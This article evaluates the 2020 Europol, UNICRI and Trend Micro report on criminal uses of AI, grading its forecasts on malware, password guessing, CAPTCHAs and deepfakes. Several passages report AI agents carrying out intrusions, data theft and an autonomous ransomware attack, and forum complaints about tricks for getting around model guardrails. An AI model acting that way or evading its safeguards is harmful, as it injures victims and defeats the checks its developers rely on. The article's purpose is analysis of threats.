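# The 2020 report by Europol, UNICRI and Trend Micro on criminal uses of AI, and how its forecasts fared

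## What was the 2020 report, and how did its authors reach their findings?

*Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, by Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol, examines how criminals exploit artificial intelligence (AI) and how they might exploit it in the future. It was published on 19 November 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. Its three parts are a survey of current misuse, a set of future scenarios, and a case study of deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with AI to seem genuine.

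An unusual mix of organisations published the report. Europol is the EU's police agency. Its European Cybercrime Centre, set up in 2013, helps national police forces fight online fraud, child sexual exploitation and attacks on critical infrastructure. UNICRI, the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute, was founded in 1968 and does research and training. It opened a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague in 2017. Trend Micro is a listed company that sells cybersecurity products, as UNICRI (2020) noted in its press release for the launch.

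Seven people wrote the report: Vincenzo Ciancaglini, Craig Gibson and David Sancho of Trend Micro, Odhran McCarthy and Maria Eira of UNICRI, and Philipp Amann and Aglika Klayn of Europol. They do not say who wrote which parts. Trend Micro's contribution is the easiest to identify, because the authors searched its databases and cite several of its earlier papers. The passage on AI and ciphers draws on Europol's studies of encryption, and the case study mentions a deepfake detection challenge that UNICRI ran in 2019.

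The three organizations say the project began with one question: "Has anyone witnessed any examples of criminals abusing artificial intelligence?" Much of their answer was about what criminals might do with AI, rather than abuse anyone had witnessed.

### Machine learning, GANs and crime for hire

Most of the techniques in the report rely on machine learning. A programmer who writes a spam filter by hand lists rules, such as blocking a certain phrase or trusting a certain sender. With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies many messages already labeled as spam or not spam, and an algorithm adjusts a set of numbers, called the model, until the filter's answers match the labels. Because nobody wrote those numbers as rules, it is hard to explain why the filter flagged a particular message or to notice that someone has tampered with the filter. The authors return to this opacity more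 than once because attackers can use it to hide.

A generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, is a pair of models trained against each other. The generator produces fakes, such as portraits of people who do not exist. The discriminator receives a mixture of fakes and real photographs and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training adjusts the generator to fool the discriminator more often, and the discriminator to catch the better fakes. After enough rounds, the discriminator can barely tell the fakes from the real photographs, and the generator is ready for use. The same procedure works on other material. For example, researchers trained a GAN on leaked passwords to generate likely new ones.

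GANs are hard to defend against because developers can use any flaw that exposes a fake to train the model further. Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) gives the example of early deepfake videos, in which faces did not blink because photographs rarely show people with their eyes shut. After researchers pointed this out, developers added footage of people blinking, and the flaw went away.

Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools and services to people who could not build them. In 2020, sellers on Russian forums were renting out XEvil, a program that solves CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to tell people from automated programs), for 4,000 rubles a week, then about $54. An AI tool takes expertise and training data to build, but a developer can recover the cost by selling access to many customers, so the authors expected this trade to put AI in the hands of criminals with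 little technical skill. Crime-as-a-service is thriving. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes fraudsters who outsource the theft of cryptocurrency, and a growing market in rented ransomware, the malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data for ransom.

### Use and abuse, present and future

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol distinguish malicious uses of AI, which are crimes committed with AI as a tool, from malicious abuses, which are attacks on someone else's AI system to break it or get around it. They also separate present uses and abuses, for which documented cases and research exist, from future ones, for which there is "no evidence or literature yet".

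Renting out XEvil is an example of a present use. As a present abuse, the authors describe an attacker who takes over an internet-connected speaker and plays a spoken command to an Amazon Alexa or Google Home in the same room. A future use would be an automated phone scam that clones the voice of a friend who is supposedly stranded abroad without money. A future abuse would be malware that alters the numbers inside a machine-learning model on the victim's computer, whereas today's malware tampers with ordinary program code.

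The present and future parts of the report are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Published research is enough to make an item "present", so that part includes both tools that criminals were already renting and DeepLocker, a prototype that IBM researchers built to show how malware could conceal its intended target inside a neural network. The future part includes things that had already happened. It mentions anecdotal reports of manipulated video fooling banks' "know your customer" (KYC) identity checks, and Cerber, a ransomware family whose makers had added a component to evade machine-learning detection.

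The report also uses its terms inconsistently. Under the heading "Abusing AI Cloud Services", the authors look for malware that calls on such services, which by their own definition is a use rather than an abuse. The deepfake chapter has the same problem. None of this ruins the scheme, but readers cannot assume that "present" means criminals were engaged in the activity in 2020.

| Part | Contents | Main basis |
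|---|---|---|
| Present: cases and research | AI malware; AI cloud services; smart assistants; password guessing; CAPTCHA breaking; AI-aided encryption | Researchers' demonstrations, some forum posts, malware searches |
| Present: forum trends | Bots that imitate people on social networks; game cheats; AI-supported hacking; cryptocurrency trading; social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) | Posts and advertisements |
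| Future scenarios | Social engineering at scale; content generation and parsing; lifelike fake profiles; smarter robocalls; criminal business intelligence; tricking self-driving cars and drones; escaping face recognition; polluting training data; stock market manipulation; false sensor data; bank insiders; tampering with models; AI-supported ransomware; evading AI detection and voice checks | Reasoning from trends, with a few past cases |
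| Deepfake case study | Seven scenarios: disinformation, securities fraud, extortion, crimes against children, obstruction of justice, cryptojacking (hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency), illicit markets | News reports, research, speculation |

### Where the findings came from

The authors drew on four kinds of evidence, and they differ a lot in what they can show.

In March 2020 the three bodies held a workshop with participants from the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce (a group of cybercrime investigators based at Europol), the International Criminal Court, and the advisory groups of Europol's cybercrime centre. Investigators sometimes know of cases that never reach the press, so the workshop was the most direct way to answer the opening question. But the report does not link particular findings to the workshop, so readers cannot tell whether any participant had seen a criminal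 use AI.

The report relies mostly on published research. It has just over 200 references, and its section on malware draws heavily on talks at the hacker conferences Black Hat and DEF CON. These talks usually present a proof of concept, a working demonstration that a skilled person can use a technique under favourable conditions. Such a demonstration doesn't show whether criminals would bother to use the technique, and the authors themselves suggest that deepfake crime was still rare because older methods were cheaper and easier.

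The authors also read underground forums, the online boards where criminals trade tools, services and advice. They found sellers' prices, an advertisement for a tool to clone a voice from five seconds of audio, and a user asking how to get DeepExploit, an automated hacking program, to work. These posts are evidence of interest from people much closer to crime than conference speakers are, but the evidence is thin. The authors concede that there were not yet a significant number of AI discussions, and one of their examples, a thread about bots that trade cryptocurrency, describes something that need not be a crime.

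Advertisements are also unreliable because sellers lie. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho examined Xanthorox, a later product whose operator charged $300 a month for an uncensored chatbot supposedly running on private servers. The evidence suggested that it was actually one or more mainstream commercial models in disguise. Reading forums can also miss private activity, and it may be missing more now, since Europol reported in 2026 that users were leaving the large, established forums for smaller, invitation-only spaces.

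The malware searches were the closest the report came to a test. The authors wrote detection rules in YARA, a standard format for describing patterns in files, and ran them on VirusTotal, an online service that checks files with many antivirus engines. The rules looked for text from three popular machine-learning toolkits (TensorFlow, PyTorch and RapidMiner). To exclude harmless programs, the authors counted only files that several antivirus engines had flagged (at least two according to the main text, more than two according to the rules in the appendix). In a separate search, they checked two Trend Micro datasets for malware that contacted AI services run by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud companies.

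Both searches found nothing, but they could have missed malware that used AI. The PyTorch rule in the appendix matches only the line "import torch" in Python files, so it would miss a program compiled into another format. All three rules would miss a home-made model. More important, the searches could only detect AI that was included in the malware or that the malware contacted from the victim's machine. A criminal who runs a password guesser at home or writes scam emails with a language model leaves no such trace. The authors acknowledge that they could not prove that no malware used machine learning.

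Other researchers had published forecasts earlier. In 2018 Miles Brundage and colleagues, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, divided the threats into digital, physical and political ones, and the opening of the 2020 report uses the same three adjectives. In August 2020 University College London publicised Caldwell and colleagues' ranking of crimes that AI could assist. Deepfakes ranked first, a result that Europol later cited. The November 2020 report focused less on ranking crimes and more on the criminals' side of the market, which it documented with forum screenshots and malware searches.

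### Recommendations and follow-ups

The report's recommendations fall into five groups. Under "AI for good", it recommends that police and the security industry use AI against crime and share good practice. Under research, it calls for regular assessments of future threats. Under secure design, it recommends building in security and privacy from the start, with technical standards to match. Under policy, it calls for rules that do not depend on one technology, for public debate and oversight of police AI, and for less politically loaded rhetoric about AI in cybersecurity. Outreach covers public-private partnerships, training and awareness campaigns.

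It is hard to credit this list with any particular later law or standard. Several items endorse work that was already under way in 2020, such as the EU's framework for trustworthy AI and a European standards group on securing AI, and most of the rest are too general to link to a specific result. The call for continuing threat assessments is a partial exception, because two of the three bodies later produced them.

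Within a year, three of the report's authors, Sancho, Eira and Klayn, were adding cases. Their 2021 slides, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, include a $35 million bank theft involving a cloned voice. Europol's Innovation Lab published its deepfakes report on 28 April 2022, according to eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology*. That report reused most of the 2020 list of criminal uses. At the end of March 2023, the lab issued a report on large language models, the AI systems that write prose and computer code on request. It drew on workshops in which experts tested ChatGPT on potentially criminal tasks, according to eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*.

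Trend Micro published updates in 2023, early 2024 and mid-2024, and a fourth on 28 January 2026. Ciancaglini and Sancho, who co-wrote the 2020 report, wrote the fourth. They recall that in 2023 it was unclear whether generative AI would become as serious a threat as it could be. In the fourth update, they describe a move from experiment to industry.

### How to judge the forecasts

The report gives no dates or probabilities for its future scenarios. The introduction describes them as likely to happen in the "not-too-distant future", but the individual entries mostly use "could" and "might". Nobody can score such statements like weather forecasts, by checking whether it rains about seven times in ten when the forecast gives a 70% chance. It is also very hard to refute a claim that something "could" happen when the claim has no date.

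Trend Micro also had a commercial interest, since it sells protection and gains when customers worry. Its publicity made stronger claims than the report. Trend Micro (2020) quoted its head of forward-looking threat research, Martin Roesler, as saying that AI was "already being used" for password guessing, CAPTCHA breaking and voice cloning, whereas the report's conclusion calls the attacks it describes mostly theoretical. However, the report includes two searches that found nothing, which a company interested only in sales would probably have left out. The later updates come from the same company, so independent confirmation is useful where it exists.

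What one can still ask of each claim is how far criminals have taken it up. Four grades cover the possible answers:

- *Widespread*: criminals do this routinely, and police or several independent investigators report it as common.
- *Isolated cases*: there is at least one documented real attack, but no good evidence of regular use.
- *Demonstrated only*: researchers or others have shown that the technique works, and no criminal case is on record.
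- *No case found*: the public record offers neither a criminal case nor a convincing demonstration.

A forum advertisement alone does not count as a case, for the reasons Xanthorox illustrates. Attacks by state hackers show that a technique works against real victims, but they need separate treatment. Ciancaglini and Sancho warn that such groups have money and patience that ordinary criminals lack. The last grade is the weakest, because an undetected crime would also receive it.

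## Have criminals used AI to write malware, guess passwords and break CAPTCHAs?

### Malware in 2020

Security researchers, not criminals, built all the AI malware that Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol described in 2020. The most elaborate example was DeepLocker, an IBM prototype that hides both its target and its harmful code.

Malware aimed at a particular victim usually checks where it is running before it does any damage. An analyst who finds that check learns who the target is, and antivirus companies can use it to recognise the program. DeepLocker replaces the readable check with a neural network. The network takes in information about the machine and its surroundings (installed software, location, even sound and video), and its output serves as a decryption key, which unlocks the harmful code only on the intended machine. An analyst who captures the program has only the network's numbers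 and the encrypted data, and it is next to impossible to work out the target from them.

Malware writers could already do something similar without AI. Part of Gauss, a spying program that Kaspersky analysed in 2012, would decrypt only on a computer with a particular configuration, and Kaspersky could not decrypt it. A neural network is more flexible because it can recognise a face or voice that varies a little each time. But the code must still decrypt itself to run, and security software can catch it then. No criminal case is known, so the grade is *demonstrated only*.

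The 2020 report called the techniques that researchers had studied "proof that criminals are already taking steps" to broaden their use of AI. This does not follow, because one sentence earlier the report had described the attacks as mostly theoretical and the work of security researchers. Its closest example of a criminal using any of these hacking tools was the forum user who needed help with DeepExploit. The closing chapter says only that it is "plausible" that malware developers were already using AI unnoticed, which is as much as the evidence supports.

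The report's own search of VirusTotal found nothing, so it did not support the bolder claim either. But the search counted only files that several antivirus engines had flagged, so it would have missed any malware that used AI to evade them. AVPASS, a research tool described a few pages earlier in the report, disguised more than 5,000 samples of Android malware so well that no engine on VirusTotal detected them.

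The 2020 report found no malware that contacted AI cloud services and gave two possible explanations. Using such services at scale might cost too much, and it might expose the criminal. The second explanation has held up well.

### Malware that calls a language model

In their January 2026 update, Ciancaglini and Sancho list five malware families of the kind the 2020 searches were meant to find. Each one sends requests to a language model while it runs and uses the code the model returns.

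| Malware | What the model supplies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Ransomware, or code that gives an attacker remote control | No known victims; probably dates from 2023 |
| LameHug (also PROMPTSTEAL) | Code to find and steal information | Sent to Ukrainian state agencies; Ukraine's response team suspects Russian state hackers |
| PromptLock (also Ransomware 3.0) | Ransomware that differs with each infection | Matches a prototype from New York University |
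| PROMPTFLUX | New disguises for its own code | Unfinished, apparently still in testing |
| QUIETVAULT | Code to search for more data worth stealing | Google reported use in real operations |

Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that this method will spread, because it has drawbacks that ordinary malware does not. Malware that calls a commercial model needs an access key, and the AI company can revoke the key as soon as it notices the attack, which disables the malware everywhere at once. PromptLock avoids this problem by downloading a whole model to each infected machine, but the victim is likely to notice an 11-gigabyte download. The results are also unpredictable. If a criminal has 100 infected machines request the same new function from a chatbot, some will get code that works differently and some will get code that does not work.

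Their reasoning is persuasive, but it applies only to malware that still needs a model after its release. A programmer who uses a chatbot to write malware and then sends out the finished program avoids these problems.

The 2020 report forecast that malware would progress from looking for "everything that resembles a phone number" to looking for, say, the emergency contacts of a company's senior managers. Two of the five families, LameHug and QUIETVAULT, partly fulfil this forecast because a model writes their searches, but searching for files is easier than understanding what is in them. Criminals have had more success using AI to read documents after stealing them, as an extortion case from 2025 shows. The forecast's rating is *isolated cases*, although most of the reading has happened outside the malware.

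### AI-run intrusions and extortion

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. An agent is a model that can run programs and act on the results, step after step. This one helped the criminal find weak systems, break into them and collect passwords. It then analysed the stolen financial records to help decide how much to demand, and some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data but did not use ransomware to encrypt it.

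In its second major disclosure, in November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign against roughly 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and outside researchers questioned how autonomous the attack had been.

The first reported case of an AI agent running a ransomware attack from start to finish came in July 2026. According to *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026), the agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and collected credentials for cloud and AI services. It then compromised a production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration items and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it diagnosed the problem in 31 seconds. The security firm Sysdig named the operation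 JadePuffer and said that no human had directed it. *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) also attributes the claim that the attack was the first of its kind to the researchers.

JadePuffer was technically impressive but would not have worked as a business. The agent never saved the decryption key, so nobody could have restored the data even if the victim had paid. Ransomware gangs depend on victims believing that paying will get their data back, and a gang that regularly made this mistake would soon struggle to collect ransoms.

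An established gang used AI more cautiously. In November 2026 the security company Bitdefender described an attack on European schools with 3AM ransomware, in which a human operator did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu calls it the first such case the company had investigated. In *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, Woollacott (2026) attributes the campaign to the 3AM group itself.

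Much larger figures have also been reported, such as the one in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, from October 2026. "Linked" could mean anything from a chatbot polishing an email to an agent carrying out the break-in. It seems unlikely that agents were running most ransomware attacks in October if a large security company encountered its first hybrid case around the same time.

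The 2020 forecast of AI-supported ransomware is therefore graded *isolated cases*, though the grade may soon change. The report envisaged attacks that spread themselves, as WannaCry did, with neural networks choosing targets and switching off defences. In the recent cases, AI seems instead to have done some or all of the work of a human intruder.

### The Cambridge-led study

The best evidence against the idea that AI has transformed cybercrime in general comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, which first appeared in March 2026. They wanted to know what ordinary cybercriminals were doing with generative AI, rather than what security companies had found in a few striking cases.

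The researchers used CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it), and found 97,895 threads started between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025. They sorted these by topic with software, then analysed 3,203 of them by hand. Of those, 600 were drawn at random, half of them spread across the topics, and the other 2,603 were picked out by a language model as relevant to vibe coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

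About 80% of the threads the language model selected were relevant, but its labels for whether a writer had overcome a barrier or changed working habits were almost always wrong. The researchers ignored those labels and relied on their own reading. The topic software left 43.7% of the threads on one forum's AI boards unclassified, so the study's counts over time are less reliable than its findings from close reading.

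The findings on skill were fairly consistent. Experienced programmers said that chatbots saved them time on routine code, much as searching the web had done before. Beginners got little from them, because they could not tell which part of a program had failed or what to ask for next. It was also easier for beginners to use the many ready-made scripts on the forums. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a language model discovering a new vulnerability or meaningfully improving malware. When one user explained how to get a program past Windows Defender with a chatbot's help, others replied with mockery. AI made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where criminals were already automating as much as they could.

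From late 2024, forum users also complained that tricks for getting around guardrails, the restrictions that AI companies build into their models, were hard to find and often stopped working within days. Anyone determined enough could still get around the guardrails, but the extra effort made it harder to build a business on these tricks.

The researchers later added a sample that ran to 10 July 2026, which changed some of their findings. From January 2026, many forum users took up vibe coding, mostly with Claude and mostly for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still struggled. A typical poster announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that it made no money.

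Open forums do not show what criminals do in invitation-only groups. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but argue that if AI were transforming hacking, somebody would be selling the tools and tutorials on the forums. This is a good argument about the mass market, though it is weaker for a group like 3AM, which has no reason to share its methods with strangers.

Some beginners have succeeded, at least in part. In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man with no background in IT who had used chatbots to create a ransomware-like program, although they found no victims. In August 2025 Anthropic reported on a seller who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have built its main features without Claude. In 2020 Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had warned that GPT-3, a language model that could turn a description into working code, might foster a new generation of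 "script kiddies", people with little skill who attack with ready-made tools. That forecast gets the rating *isolated cases*. The three organisations were right about what the technology would be able to do, but they overestimated how much beginners needed it.

JadePuffer and the 3AM attack are consistent with the study, which acknowledges a few widely reported cases and denies only that the hacking side of cybercrime had changed structurally by mid-2026. Both reports came from companies that sell protection, so their claims call for some caution. But the 3AM case came after the study's data ended, and the study cannot show what happened in the second half of the year.

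### Passwords

Websites normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is hard to turn back into the password. A thief who steals the hashes has to guess likely passwords, hash each guess and compare the result with the stolen hashes, billions of times if necessary. HashCat, a standard program for this, takes known passwords and varies them by rules that people have written, such as adding digits or replacing "a" with "4".

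In *PassGAN*, Hitaj and Ateniese (2017) replaced the handwritten rules with a GAN. They trained it on about 23.7 million passwords leaked from the company RockYou. The generator turned random numbers into strings of up to 10 characters, and the discriminator compared these with the real passwords. After 199,000 rounds of training, the generator's strings resembled passwords that people choose. The GAN learned common patterns, such as names followed by numbers, from the leaked passwords alone.

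According to Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol, PassGAN matched 51% to 73% more passwords than HashCat alone. They left out an important detail: the gain came from using PassGAN and HashCat together. On the RockYou test, HashCat's rules matched 630,068 passwords, and PassGAN then found another 320,365 that HashCat had missed, an increase of 51%. The 73% comes from a test on passwords leaked from LinkedIn. If HashCat finds 1,000 passwords, the paper's results work out like this:

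| Method | RockYou | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| HashCat alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PassGAN alone | 1,074 | 1,237 |
| Both together | 1,508 | 1,733 |

Even these figures overstate PassGAN's performance, because it made about 7 billion different guesses while HashCat made 362 million. When PassGAN had made roughly as many guesses as HashCat, it had found only 474 RockYou passwords for every 1,000 that HashCat found. Hitaj and Ateniese acknowledge this. They argue that guesses are easy to store and that an attacker can run the faster tool first. That is reasonable when someone has stolen the hashes and can make as many guesses as they like, but not when a login page locks after a few attempts.

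*On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey* (2022) notes that PassGAN did overtake its rivals, but only after about a billion guesses, and that its training is unstable. Language models have since done better. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking tools, reports that PassGPT, a small language model trained on leaked passwords, recovered 41.9% of a test set, compared with 23.33% for the best GANs.

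The more important change for criminals may be that they often don't need to guess passwords. Malware called infostealers copies passwords from a victim's browser, and other criminals buy them in bulk. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that stolen or misused credentials were the most common way for attackers to get in, at 22% of breaches. JadePuffer's agent also collected credentials as it went along. The 2020 report said that AI password guessers were "already in use by hackers and other criminals", but its example was a forum post listing free tools. Without a documented attack, the grade is *demonstrated only*. That may well be too low, since guessing passwords in private leaves little trace.

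### CAPTCHAs and encryption

XEvil was the strongest example of criminal AI in the 2020 report, because sellers were already renting it out. Besides the weekly rate, they charged 10,000 rubles (about $136) a month for a neural network that they claimed could solve the CAPTCHAs on pages run by Yandex, the Russian search company. The report suggested using more varied colours and shapes in CAPTCHAs, but said this would probably delay criminals only slightly.

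They were right to be pessimistic about CAPTCHAs. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles and colleagues gave puzzles to 1,400 people and compared the results with published figures for bots. People were right 50% to 85% of the time, depending on the puzzle, and bots 85% to 100%. A year later, Plesner and colleagues reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that image-recognition software solved every Google picture puzzle they gave it.

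Large campaigns have also used automated CAPTCHA solving. In April 2025 the security company SentinelOne described AkiraBot, a program that had posted spam on at least 80,000 websites. It wrote its messages with an OpenAI model and used commercial solving services to get past CAPTCHAs. In 2023 Microsoft took action against a group that had created about 750 million fake Microsoft accounts for sale and also sold ways to bypass CAPTCHAs. Investigators cannot always tell whether software or low-paid workers solved a given puzzle, but a service on this scale justifies the word *widespread*.

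Websites have responded by relying less on puzzles. Many now check a visitor's browser, device and behaviour in the background, and show a puzzle only if something looks suspicious. Criminals have adapted to this too. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users talked much more in 2026 about racks of real mobile phones and internet connections routed through private homes, both of which help a bot pass for an ordinary visitor.

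AI-aided encryption has had much less practical effect. In 2016 Google researchers trained two neural networks to exchange messages that a third could not read, and the 2020 report suggested that criminals might protect their communications this way. The grade is *demonstrated only*, and criminals have little reason to adopt the technique while ordinary encryption is free and far better tested.

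## Did deepfakes and machine-written text become common tools of fraud?

Very few of the deepfakes known in 2020 had anything to do with fraud. In September 2019 the AI company Deeptrace found about 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96% of which were pornographic. Nearly all of the pornographic videos put a female celebrity's face on a performer's body. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol cited only a handful of frauds, most of which used a fake voice rather than a fake face.

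The best-known alleged voice-cloning fraud took place in March 2019. The head of a UK energy firm sent nearly £200,000 to a Hungarian bank account after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The only public evidence that software produced the voice is a statement from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. The security company Symantec knew of three such thefts, including this one. Deeptrace's count would not have included any of them because it covered publicly posted videos, and a fraudster who needs to fool only one person has no reason to post a fake publicly.

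### How a face swap works

The 2020 report describes two ways to make a deepfake, a GAN and an autoencoder. The autoencoder is simpler and was popular for face swaps. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. Training adjusts both parts until the rebuilt picture looks like the original.

To swap the faces of two people, A and B, a programmer trains one encoder on pictures of both, but gives each person a separate decoder. If E is the encoder and D the decoder, training aims for two results:

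- D_A(E(picture of A)) ≈ the same picture of A
- D_B(E(picture of B)) ≈ the same picture of B

The encoder feeds both decoders, so it learns to record what the two faces have in common, such as the position of the eyes and mouth. Each decoder learns what one person looks like. After training, the program encodes a picture of A and passes the numbers to B's decoder (D_B(E(picture of A))), which produces B's face with A's expression and head angle. The program repeats this for every frame of the video.

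This would not work with two separate encoders, since decoder B could not decode numbers from an encoder it had never been trained with. The method's main drawback was that it needed many pictures. In 2020, a service that needed only 250 photos counted as progress. By 2024, a free program called Deep-Live-Cam could put a stranger's face on a live video call using a single photo.

### Why criminals held back

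The 2020 report gave three possible reasons why criminals had barely adopted deepfakes. People usually exposed a fake quickly, so its effect soon wore off. A convincing video took skills that few criminals had. And older kinds of fraud were easier, cheaper and more effective.

Lack of skill is no longer much of an obstacle to using deepfakes for fraud. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that some deepfake services were free by the end of 2025, and that a few seconds of audio from a social media video were enough to clone a voice.

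Exposing fakes quickly still limits those that need a public audience, but it never did much to protect fraud victims, because a fake phone call only has to be convincing until the money is gone.

The third reason has held up best. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to pay the wrong account. Victims reported losing $3.05 billion to it in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only about $30 million of that, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some victims will not have noticed that a machine wrote the email, so the true share is probably higher than 1%. Still, deepfakes are now so cheap that cost can't explain why they are rare in this kind of fraud, and an ordinary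 email often seems to be enough.

### The seven deepfake scenarios

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol also listed seven ways criminals might soon use deepfakes. In the table below, the figure on children comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse. The finding on extortion comes from Interpol's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*.

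| Scenario | Grade | Case or official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Widespread | A robocall in a clone of President Biden's voice, two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024 |
| Securities fraud | Isolated cases | Fake videos of the head of India's National Stock Exchange recommending shares, 2024 |
| Extortion | Widespread | Interpol calls online sexual blackmail and harassment in Africa pervasive, and often aided by deepfakes |
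| Crimes against children | Widespread | The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024 |
| Obstruction of justice | Isolated cases | A California judge threw out a housing lawsuit in 2025 because of a deepfaked witness video |
| Cryptojacking | Isolated cases | A website for deepfake hobbyists that formed part of a cryptojacking scheme, reported by 2020 |
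| Illicit markets | Widespread | 16 "nudifying" websites that San Francisco's city attorney sued in 2024 had 200 million visits in six months |

The New Hampshire call told Democrats to save their votes for November. It fits well with the 2020 forecast that fakes would be most useful just before an election, when there is little time to correct them. Federal regulators fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges. Such fakes are common. The security company Recorded Future found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024. But many of their makers are political operatives or governments, so this scenario is weaker evidence about ordinary criminals than the grade suggests.

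In May 2023 a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter, and US share prices dipped for a few minutes. This scare is more famous than the Indian videos but is a weaker example of securities fraud, because there is no evidence that anyone planned to profit from it.

Fake nude images have changed sexual blackmail, or sextortion, because blackmailers no longer need a real picture. It is hard to say how often this happens. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* cites a sextortion figure of 600,000 from TrendAI, part of Trend Micro. But Interpol describes TrendAI's data for South Africa as showing only "potential" deepfake use, so the total is not a reliable count of fakes. The FBI separately warned about this kind of blackmail in 2023, which is part of the reason for the higher grade.

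The evidence is much stronger for AI-made images of child abuse. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against a platform that distributed them. Ciancaglini and Sancho add that the large number of fakes makes it harder for investigators to find real children who need rescuing.

Two of the report's scenarios had already happened when it was written. It mentions both the cryptojacking website and a UK custody case in which someone submitted a fake recording of the father making threats. Fake AI tools have since proved to be a good lure, but cryptojacking is a minor use of them. In 2025 Google's security researchers described a group that advertised fake AI video generators on Facebook and LinkedIn, but its malware stole passwords and other data instead of mining cryptocurrency.

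### Cloned voices and video calls

Criminals now often claim to have kidnapped a victim's relative and play a cloned voice begging for help, rather than posing as a stranded friend as in the 2020 report's scenario. Ciancaglini and Sancho call this "virtual kidnapping". The FBI has also warned that criminals were sending AI-made voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Voice cloning therefore rates as *widespread*, but the reported losses are small. According to iTnews, Americans reported losing about $5 million in 2025 to distress calls with an AI element. That figure relies on frightened victims to judge whether they heard a cloned voice or a human impression.

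Fake video has been used in fewer thefts, but one of them was much larger. In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. He changed his mind after joining a video call where the chief financial officer and several colleagues appeared to be present. He made 15 transfers totaling about $25.6 million, nearly as much as the losses Americans reported to the FBI from all AI-related business email compromise in 2025.

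Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from public videos and added fake voices. If so, the theft didn't require a live face swap, but it did depend on a junior employee listening without asking many questions. Singapore police reported a similar theft of about $499,000 in 2025. Both cases are serious, but the grade for video-call theft is still *isolated cases*.

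Fraudsters also target job interviews. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe how North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-enhanced photos to get remote jobs at technology companies. Some kept the jobs for months or years, sending their salaries to the state and stealing data. The closest example in the 2020 report was "Katie Jones", a fake LinkedIn profile that used an AI-made portrait and had connected with US officials.

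### Identity checks

Many banks let a new customer open an account from home by photographing an identity document and recording a short video. Software compares the two faces and looks for signs of a live person, such as a turn of the head. To beat the check, a criminal with a stolen document can use a live face swap to replace their own face with the owner's, and feed the altered video to the bank's app in place of the camera feed.

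Evidence of deepfake fraud is now firmer than the anecdotes of 2020. In 2023, Hong Kong police arrested six people over a scheme that used stolen identity cards to apply for loans and open bank accounts, and in which deepfakes had fooled face recognition at least 20 times. In 2024, the US Treasury's financial crime unit said that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes. Ciancaglini and Sancho found sellers on underground forums who offered criminals ways to get past face recognition checks with deepfakes, along with tutorials and customer support.

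The grade is *widespread*, though much of the evidence about how fast the problem is growing comes from companies that sell protection against it. Small Wars Journal's *Interpol Releases Report on AI Cybercrime in Africa* (2026) relays Interpol's finding that deepfakes and synthetic identities increasingly defeat biometric checks. Interpol's report cites Sumsub, which sells identity verification, on the growth of AI-made identities in Central Africa.

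### GPT-3 and automated scams

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, five months before the report came out. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol thought GPT-3 might become "the next deepfake" in its impact. They expected criminals to use such models to write phishing emails in less common languages and to imitate a chief executive's writing style from a few samples.

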